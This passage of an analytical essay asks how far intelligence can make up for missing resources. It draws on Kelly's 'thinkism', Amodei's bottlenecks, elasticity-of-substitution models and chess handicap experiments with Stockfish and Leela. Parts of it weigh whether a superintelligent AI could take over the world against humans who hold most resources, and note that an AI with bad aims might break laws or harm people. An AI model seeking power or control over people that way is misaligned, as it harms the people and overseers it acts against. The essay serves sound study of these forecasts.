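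The record also provides much of the evidence for the other conditions, that the end state is reachable and that the handicap is not too great. Strong chess players beat 1,100-rated amateurs all the time, so nobody has to prove that the position is winnable against such an amateur. But they do it from the normal starting position, so their record is weaker evidence that they could do it without a queen. When there is no record, the forecaster has to establish both conditions some other way, and the obvious way is to describe some of the steps. The critics' demand for a mechanism is therefore weak when the record is good and much stronger when there is no record.

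### A machine that nobody has built

A superintelligence acting in the whole world is very different from a chess engine playing an amateur. Even the first condition is hard to meet. People who expect a superintelligence to cure cancer can say that its makers will give it that goal, but that assumes the makers know how. Those who predict that it will take over the world often don't claim to know its goal.

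The prediction that a smart enough AI will achieve its goal rules out nothing until someone specifies the goal. If people infer the goal only afterwards from what the AI brought about, the prediction can't fail. Arbital suggests the better approach of inferring a goal from what an agent's past actions have achieved, then predicting similar results in future. It also argues that people can sometimes recognise a means without knowing the end. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, energy and other resources are useful for so many purposes that one might expect an AI to seek them whatever its goal. This makes the forecast more specific, but predicting that an AI will seek resources is much weaker than predicting that it will get control of the world.

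A machine that nobody has built has no track record, so forecasters have to extrapolate from weaker systems. The history of computer chess shows that this can predict the outcome correctly but get the date wrong. By the 1960s, programs could beat club players. According to *Chess and Informatics*, the International Master David Levy bet AI researchers, including John McCarthy, in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet, but programs were beating grandmasters by 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The researchers had an advantage that forecasters of superintelligence lack. Everyone knew that beating a chess master was possible because better players regularly did it, whereas nobody has ever cured all diseases or taken over the world.

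Chess spectators also know more about the steps than the Stockfish example suggests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that chess programs rediscovered many of the openings that people already played. They win by controlling the centre, capturing pieces and protecting the king more consistently than human players do, not by finding secret shortcuts. An amateur who can't name Stockfish's next move could still give a fair outline of how the game will go, whereas someone who says that a superintelligence will end poverty may not be able to outline how that would happen.

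Defenders reply that the world offers many more ways to win than a chessboard does. An Alignment Forum entry, *rich domain*, calls a domain rich if it has too many strategies for people to search through and they can't rule out a given result from what they know of its workings. *Real is rich* argues that almost every real-world problem is rich, or might be for all anyone knows. Its example is a chess game between people in a room, where a player could win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or moving the pieces while nobody is looking. On this view, even noughts and crosses is rich when people play it in the real world, and a ranking of domains in the same entry places that version above Go as pure logic.

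This is a fair reason to doubt anyone who claims to have listed everything that a superintelligence could do. It gives less support to the claim that the machine would succeed, because being unable to rule out a result is different from having a reason to expect it. The definition of a rich domain includes this kind of ignorance as well as a large number of strategies. Other people can also act outside the game. A referee may notice the missing rook, and an opponent who suspects cheating can call the police or walk out.

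The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a related objection to using chess as a model. Human players can't consult an engine during a game, but people in a real conflict with an AI would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. They also think greater ability brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, since events years ahead are hard for anyone to predict, partly because of chaos. As evidence they cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, yet earned three times as much as the doctors.

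The Swedish figures suggest that running a large company takes more than a high test score, but they don't show that ability makes little difference. In the same data, the heads of larger companies scored higher, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest group. The data also cover only differences among people, so they are weak evidence about a system far beyond the human range.

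*Playing in the dark* gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who brought brilliant young analysts known as the "Whiz Kids" into his department in the 1960s. The records of the American deliberations over Vietnam show careful reasoning at every step, yet the war was a catastrophe. This is a useful warning against assuming that success in quantitative analysis will carry over to war. But McNamara's opponents were also intelligent and had strong reasons to keep fighting, so the case can't show what would happen if one side were far more capable than the other.

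Whether the desired end state exists depends on the problem. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that people often fail to find a much more efficient solution because there isn't one, which is surely true of some problems. For most diseases, nobody knows whether a cure is possible, so a prediction that one will be found has to include that uncertainty. The fourth condition is equally uncertain for a takeover, because people would begin with nearly all the money, weapons and hardware.

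Outcome prediction can still be useful for AI. If a system has solved hundreds of problems of one kind, we can reasonably expect it to solve the next one, even if nobody can guess the method. The inference is weaker for tasks less like those in the system's record. To support the claim that a system will be "far better than people at nearly everything", the record would have to cover nearly everything.

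### Feats that look impossible

People may also underestimate what intelligence can achieve. The pseudonymous writer Expertium argues this in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025), a reply to those who say that a superintelligence could do nothing very strange because "intelligence is not magic". Expertium agrees that no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics, but thinks that some people already do things that most others would call impossible.

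Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of identifying places from photographs, recognised Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire flew over New York in a helicopter for 20 minutes, then made a nineteen-foot drawing of it with the right number of floors and windows in every building. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, has played ten opponents at once blindfolded. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. Expertium considers the Guzmán and Voss examples especially relevant to controlling AI.

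Several commenters doubted that intelligence was responsible. Rainbolt credits his skill largely to deliberate practice, and one commenter noted that the video was a selection of his best guesses and that dozens of players are better. Strong chess players already have to picture positions many moves ahead, so playing blindfold adds less difficulty than it seems to. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother ran the business and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Surrounded hostage-takers often do best to surrender, because American police won't let them trade hostages for an escape. Voss may therefore have persuaded the robbers to do what was already in their interest, which is impressive but much easier than persuading them to act against it.

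Another commenter offered a better prison story. Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, had no cartel to pay his guards, but he won them over with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. Still, a great many prisoners would have liked to do the same, and we can't judge how much his ability mattered without knowing how often equally able prisoners tried and failed.

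Expertium's examples weaken the argument "I can't imagine how anyone could do that, so it can't happen". Someone who had never heard of Wiltshire might have been sure that nobody could memorize a city. But the examples show only that the feats were possible, and some of the most astonishing ones would give a machine little power. One reader remarked that a camera can record New York and a chess engine can replace Carlsen, but owning both does not make anyone a ruler.

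Defenders also reply that a machine could combine many such skills and run copies of itself in parallel, whereas no person could have the skills of Rainbolt, Carlsen and Voss at once. This is a reasonable extrapolation, because language models already have broad knowledge across more fields than any single expert covers. Whether the skills would be dangerous together depends on which ones they are.

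The objection about practice is harder to assess, because machines can practise too. Crowder reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in four hours before it played Stockfish, without studying opening theory or any championship matches. This was possible because a simulated game takes very little time and computing power, and the rules determine the winner as soon as it ends. A negotiator can't practise on real hostage-takers millions of times, and a medical researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years may have to wait ten years to find out.

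## The view that other inputs set the limit

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks that delays like this one undermine the boldest forecasts about superintelligence. In "Thinkism", a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in 2045 and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. Some enthusiasts, by contrast, expected such a machine to work out protein folding within hours, email orders to laboratories that make short proteins, and receive the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier two days later.

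Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". He accepts that people can probably build machines smarter than themselves, and that these would speed up science. But he argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading the existing papers, because the answer isn't in them. Someone has to experiment on living cells, and those experiments take days, months or years. In 2017 he added that simulations only partly avoid this delay. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one only if it leaves something out, and researchers then have to test real cells to learn whether the omission matters.

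Kelly's argument is a good reason to ask forecasters about the bottleneck instead of every step, but his conclusion is weaker than his tone suggests. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he writes that intelligence "is needed but is not sufficient". This contradicts the claim that intelligence is sufficient for a cure, but not the claim that it would bring one sooner. He also lists imagination as something that must be added to intelligence, although a machine without imagination would be poor at solving many kinds of problem. Data, equipment and time are clearer examples of inputs separate from intelligence.

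### How much data and time a problem needs

In *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, the futurist Michael Anissimov argues that people often take centuries to notice what they could already have worked out or built. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. The Assyrians had a lens at least 2,700 years ago, yet nobody discovered cells until 1665. A better thinker might find a great deal in the data that scientists already have.

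Anissimov cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of six by seven pixels, to show how little information a good thinker can need. But those participants had seen Napoleon's portrait before, and had looked at faces all their lives. They needed little new data because they already had a lot of relevant data. Biologists who want to know what a new drug does to an ageing liver may not have comparable data.

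Anissimov also thinks a superintelligence could speed up the experiments themselves. It could run them faster and more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones, so that ten experiments might replace a thousand. Choosing better experiments is his best answer to Kelly, because it depends on thinking. Running many at once doesn't shorten any single study, and it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

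His historical example is the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. He guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war, even though physical processes took as long as they always had. The first two causes he gives are higher military spending and more scientists. The example is evidence that research can go much faster, but it also supports Kelly's view that inputs other than intelligence matter a great deal.

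In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that everything Kelly said in 2017 could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine only has to outperform people. Every professional centre fielder is better than Felten at running, throwing and hitting, so it makes sense to call them all better at baseball even though the game takes many skills. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. It doesn't answer the objection to thinkism, because a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still have to wait for cells to grow.

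### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei treated the disagreement as a question of degree. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

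The system he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and runs as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little because data and social institutions already set the pace. He names five factors that could limit it:

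- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and human conversations all take time, and many experiments have to happen in sequence. A project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can reduce.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
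- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, rules for clinical trials and unwillingness to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

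Unlike the others, the fourth factor depends on the machine's aims. Amodei says that a system with good aims would not want to break laws or harm people to get a result. A system with bad aims might do both, so this limit is more likely to slow the search for a cure than to hinder a takeover.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, though never the laws of physics. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the trial system and set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

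Amodei gives a mechanism by which greater intelligence could relieve one bottleneck, clinical trials. He grants that bureaucracy slows them, but says that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to distinguish a benefit that small from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. So a machine that designed much better drugs would also shorten their trials, even if the rules stayed the same. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which won approval in nine months. The argument is weaker for conditions that develop slowly, and he concedes that people might double the human lifespan without knowing it for years.

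From this he estimates that AI could make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He says that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks intelligence limits the rate of these discoveries because a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and because many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

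This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of intelligence from other causes. Scientists who make one great discovery usually get better laboratories and students, which help with the next. Some of the delay over CRISPR also came from experimental work, since biologists did not show until 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses. Amodei gives his factor of ten as a guess, and doubts that it could be a hundred within a single year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

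Amodei expects AI to help build smarter AI, but he thinks other factors will eventually limit how useful the extra intelligence is. In his view, machines far smarter than his country of geniuses would not achieve much more. Some readers think this is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that, for most of the bottlenecks, one can't be confident that there are "0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them".

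The commenter has a point, and Amodei's benchmark is modest, because a machine somewhat smarter than a Nobel Prize winner may fall well short of a superintelligence. But he himself names several ways around the bottlenecks. Someone who expects much faster progress than he does would need to say which of the delays he describes would shrink, and roughly by how much.

### Intelligence and power

An intelligent adviser with no budget, staff or authority may change nothing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw a similar distinction between capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They use these two terms in place of intelligence, and complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have confused the debate (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger,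 2025). The distinction is central to their case that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than it resembles a new species.

According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people had ten thousand years ago, but can do vastly more because they have inherited knowledge, machines and institutions. Partly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people and organisations can keep most of the control over AI, and that a growing share of human work will be directing and supervising it.

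The history of tools supports only part of this view. It shows that intelligence achieves little without accumulated tools, but intelligent people made those tools, and no other animal has built anything comparable. An AI would also start with the tools people have already made, at least those it can operate through a computer.

In the published reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from claiming that AI's effects will be gradual to claiming that the technology is normal. This is fair, since a slow change can still be enormous. Capability can also turn into power by ordinary means. A machine that earns money can pay for equipment, and people give useful systems more access. So the distinction between capability and power doesn't prove that a very capable machine would remain weak, but it does mean that someone who predicts a powerful machine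 has to explain where the money, access and equipment would come from.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that progress on a problem depends on the amount of thinking, C, and on everything else, K, such as laboratories, data and time:

output = (0.5·C^ρ + 0.5·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves give the inputs equal weight. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their average. As ρ falls, it becomes harder to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other.

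If C and K both start at 1, output is 1. Suppose ρ is −1 and thinking, C, increases tenfold while K stays fixed. C^ρ is then 1/10. Half of that is 0.05, and adding half of K^ρ, which is 0.5, gives 0.55. Output is 1/0.55, or about 1.82, so ten times as much thinking less than doubles it. A thousand times as much thinking raises output to just under 2, and no amount can raise it above 2.

When ρ is close to 0, however, the formula approaches √(C·K), so a thousand times as much thinking gives about 32 times the output, and there is no ceiling.

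Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to prices. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms raise the ratio of machines to labour by about 2%. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements. The table gives the output for several values of σ.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
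|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | just under 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.96 | 18 | 1,024 |
| near 0 | near 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none at exactly 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Kelly and Anissimov could agree about everything a superintelligence would think and still disagree about what it would achieve, because they assume different values of ρ. Their dispute is therefore partly about the value of ρ, which people can try to measure.

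Even a low ceiling on output holds only while K is fixed. With ρ at −1 and a thousand times the thinking, doubling K doubles output to almost 4, while another thousandfold increase in thinking would add only about 0.1%. A superintelligence in that position should work on getting more laboratories, better instruments or faster experiments. Amodei expects intelligence to get around its limits this way. A forecaster should therefore say whether K would stay fixed.

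The formula also treats a genius as equivalent to a certain number of ordinary researchers. If some ideas are beyond any number of ordinary researchers, greater intelligence could achieve things that an estimate based on headcounts would leave out.

### Attempts to measure the number

AI research is a convenient case to study because companies combine human thinking with computing power and leave financial records of both. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to find out whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more chips. If researchers and computing power are complements, adding more AI systems to do research would eventually contribute almost nothing, because the chips could run only so many experiments. Runaway improvement would then require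 each advance to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have started the process, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They compared how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose and computing became cheaper. In their first model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. The second model counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

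In the formula above, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 330 if the elasticity is 2.58, but leaves output unchanged if it is 0. Both estimates use data from the same companies and years.

Whitfill and Wu's two models give different results because one counts computing as the second input and the other counts experiments at the scale of the largest models. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Since a unit of computing was getting much cheaper, the growing share suggests that companies were readily using it in place of people. But the largest models were growing so fast that the cost of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If companies need experiments of that size, the same spending suggests that they couldn't do without them. The right model depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which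 the spending figures don't show.

The data are also thin, with one observation for each company in each year and 27 in total. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training computing on both sides of their second equation, which probably pushes the estimate towards 0.

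Their first estimate is not secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from substitutes to complements. In practice, 0.89 is close to the borderline case, since at that value a thousandfold increase in thinking would produce about 16 times the output.

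Later papers have mostly chosen a value instead of measuring one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks, and says that whether any of them limits progress depends on how complementary the inputs are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are complements, and distinguishes between AI doing its existing tasks with less computing power and AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. Under that assumption, the human tasks put a ceiling on progress from the first, and the second raises that ceiling.

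### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to economic growth. In a March 2026 draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti model production as a long list of essential tasks and call the scarcest ones "weak links". If machines did every task but one in infinite quantity, the remaining task would still keep total output finite.

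Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if companies had kept improving their machines but never given them new tasks. Productivity here means output beyond what extra labour and capital explain. The estimate fits the idea that when some tasks are done extremely well, the remaining tasks soon limit the gains. One of the measurements behind it is shaky, as Jones and Tonetti admit by calling it "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year.

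In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes can't become infinite in a real economy, so the date is best read as the point where the model breaks down. These results are still changing. In the January draft, growth rose to at least 5% a year in every scenario.

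Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks below 1 rather than estimating it from their own data on automation. As support, they cite Young (2025), who found an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, the case in which output can never more than double. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, come closer to the question about thinking, because they divide the economy into intelligence and physical production. Better teaching materials, for instance, are of limited use without a teacher and a classroom. But they too borrow their elasticity from research on labour and capital, in their case in manufacturing, and nobody knows whether thinking and laboratories combine the way workers and factory machines do.

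Some of these figures therefore seem to disagree only because they describe different pairs of inputs. Jones and Tonetti point out that even if tasks are strict complements, capital and labour replace each other more easily once companies have had time to automate more tasks. An elasticity measured over a few years may therefore understate what intelligence could do over decades, as Amodei would expect. All the evidence also comes from modest changes in the supply of human thinking or ordinary machines, so predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase from it requires a long extrapolation.

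*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to their different beliefs about bottlenecks. But people who accept the weak-link model can still make very different forecasts if they disagree about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because it predicts earlier automation.

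Jones expects AI to be transformative eventually. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that its abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that this is because machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth sped up much. He adds that the same weak links could bring the dangers sooner. Producing something valuable requires every essential task to go right, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system.

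## How far skill makes up for fewer resources: evidence from chess

A strong chess player can even out a game against a much weaker one by starting without one or more pieces. Players call this giving piece odds, or queen odds if the missing piece is the queen. The handicap that makes a match even shows how much material (the pieces a player has) a given advantage in skill is worth. In the dispute over superintelligence, those who expect intelligence to prevail therefore cite the handicaps that chess programs have overcome, while those who think resources set the limit cite the handicaps at which the programs still lose.

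### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal, who has roughly a one-in-a-million chance against Stockfish in a normal game, played it with some of its pieces removed. Stockfish ran at full strength, with about a second for each move. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and two out of four when it had no bishops. When Stockfish was missing one rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, then needed about 30 more to get a win, a success rate of about 2%. Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight.

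titotal's strategy was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. At queen odds titotal began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the remaining knights and bishops would leave 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps. The extra rook helped less than its five points suggest because a rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

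The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details of a contest the amateur was bound to lose. titotal pointed out that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish would obviously win without its queen, which is false. Some resource shortages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

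That general conclusion is safe, since nobody can win a chess game with only a king. The specific numbers are much less certain, because ten games and four games are small samples and Stockfish was a poor choice for the test. It picks its moves by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply, and its developers had not trained it to play with a handicap. When every move loses against perfect play, this method does little to favor the one that would confuse an amateur. titotal noticed part of the problem and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in handicap games by choosing traps that a particular opponent would find difficult.

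### Playing against someone who makes mistakes

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, the chess site where many of these games took place, explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability has no pattern to exploit. But against an opponent who always plays rock, the random player still wins only a third of the games, while someone who noticed the habit could win all of them by playing paper.

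The grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, discusses a chess position with a similar choice. One move gave up a rook, which was almost the same as resigning. Another allowed a checkmate that began with a sacrifice and that even a grandmaster might have missed. Both moves lose against perfect play, but Kaufman calls the second better because it gives the best expected result against a real opponent.

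Kaufman belongs to a group that has adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, to play in this way. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, playing the best moves matters much less in odds games than "creating and maintaining tension". Leela may have to sacrifice a pawn or two, on top of the missing piece, to have any chance of winning.

Leela also avoids exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four. Another forum member suspected that Leela's style was a trick that worked on people and would probably fail against other programs. Kaufman replied that in his group's tests, the odds versions also did far better than normal engines against programs trained to imitate human play. He thought the advantage was smaller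 against traditional engines, but still clear.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a method that made Leela play even better. Leela chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Normally, as the search goes on, more of it goes to the opponent's strongest replies, so Leela plans for an opponent who finds them. Joshi's method stops this shift early on the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent has to move, it freezes the share of visits that each reply has received, and later visits follow those shares whether the replies turn out to be good or bad. Leela's own moves still get the full search, so it plans deeply against an opponent who is assumed to look only a little ahead.

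Joshi compared the two search methods by having Leela play a fixed opponent at queen odds. With the usual search, Leela won 23% of the time when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. With the new search, it won 37%, 58% and 82% of the time at the same three settings. The new search also raised the odds programs' ratings against people online by about 150 Elo points.

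More computation made the first version worse because it was getting better at the wrong task, finding the best move against a perfect opponent. A forecaster who knew only that Leela would search 25 times as many positions would have expected it to improve, because predicting the decline required knowing how the program worked.

### Results of the odds programs

The table shows Leela's results in the main matches. In *blitz* games each player has only a few minutes, *rapid* games last longer, and *classical* games can last for hours.

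| Opponent | Date | Missing from Leela's side | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | knight | rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | knight | rapid | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | 2024 | knight | rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | knight | classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | rook | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
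| 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | November 2025 | rook | classical | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | queen, with the opponent missing a knight | blitz | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. The Navara, Liang and Benjamin results come from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report. When Navara won, Leela was using a setting that treated opponents as weaker, but it did not yet have a neural network trained for handicaps. The score against Lenderman, from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), was an early result for the specialised network.

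In the classical event in Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook and won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which a player would expect the same score in normal games against the same opponents. That is about the strength of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. The rating may understate Leela's play, because 12 of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players' official ratings often lag behind their ability. The conditions were stricter than in most online games, with prize money for wins and draws and measures against cheating.

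Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world, and he had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster. Kaufman reports that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more difference than it did, and was surprised to lose. By December 2025 Leela had played 59 blitz games at rook odds against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing nine.

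For the queen-for-knight challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes each for the whole game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize 20–14 after losing on his first day. No other player outscored Leela at that time limit, and the next best score was 25–32. Kaufman opened a similar challenge with two knights missing on 21 March 2026.

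Most of these reports come from people who work on the odds programs, and Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers. But the opponents are well known and the games took place on a public site, so the results would be hard to invent.

In titotal's experiment, a player rated about 1,100 beat Stockfish nine times out of ten at queen odds. To break even with Leela at the same odds in blitz, a person needs to be close to International Master strength, which usually means a rating of about 2,400. Some of this difference comes from the clock, since titotal mentions no time limit for the human. The rest comes from Leela being built to play at these odds. titotal's results were a fair measure of Stockfish's play at queen odds, but they greatly underestimated how well a machine could play with that handicap.

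### What a piece is worth

The amount of skill needed to make up for a missing rook varies. VnExpress puts Leela's normal strength at over 3,600 Elo points. Without a rook, it performed at 2321 in slow games in Jerusalem, about 1,300 points lower, and at 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters, about 700 points lower. These figures are rough because ratings for programs come mostly from games against other programs.

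An extra piece also helps a skilled player more than a weak one. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident soon anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a much stronger player, even when he played without his queen. People who cite humanity's enormous resources as an advantage against a hostile AI are therefore assuming that humans would use those resources competently.

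### Why more time helps the human

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove very little because people overlook simple things when they have only seconds to move. He wanted games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela would perform several hundred points lower at long time limits, but said titled players were unwilling to play such games for small prizes and that cheating would be harder to detect.

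The two rook-odds results allow a rough estimate of how much extra time helps the human players. They had three minutes plus two seconds a move in most of the blitz games, and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move in the classical games in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, but its performance rating was nearly 600 points higher in the blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero, people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better with that much extra time, so time seems to matter slightly more in odds games. However, the two results involve different players. If the young players in Jerusalem were really 100 points stronger than their ratings, the gap would shrink to just under 500 points and the extra effect of odds would disappear.

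Time helps the human because Leela can't win from such a position unless the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem it won mainly through deep tactical complications that a master can usually work out if given long enough. Opponents still had to play extremely well to win. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess, which scores a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. In the five games that Leela lost, the human found a way to simplify into a winning endgame.

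Benjamin's victory in classical chess also depended on limiting complications. He won his first two games by reaching closed positions, in which symmetrical chains of pawns block the board and make it hard for either side to attack. But a closed position can help the side with fewer pieces. Leela often aimed for one in the queen-for-knight games, because its opponents then couldn't see how to make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so its opponents had to avoid errors for a long time with only a few minutes on the clock.

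### How much of this applies outside chess

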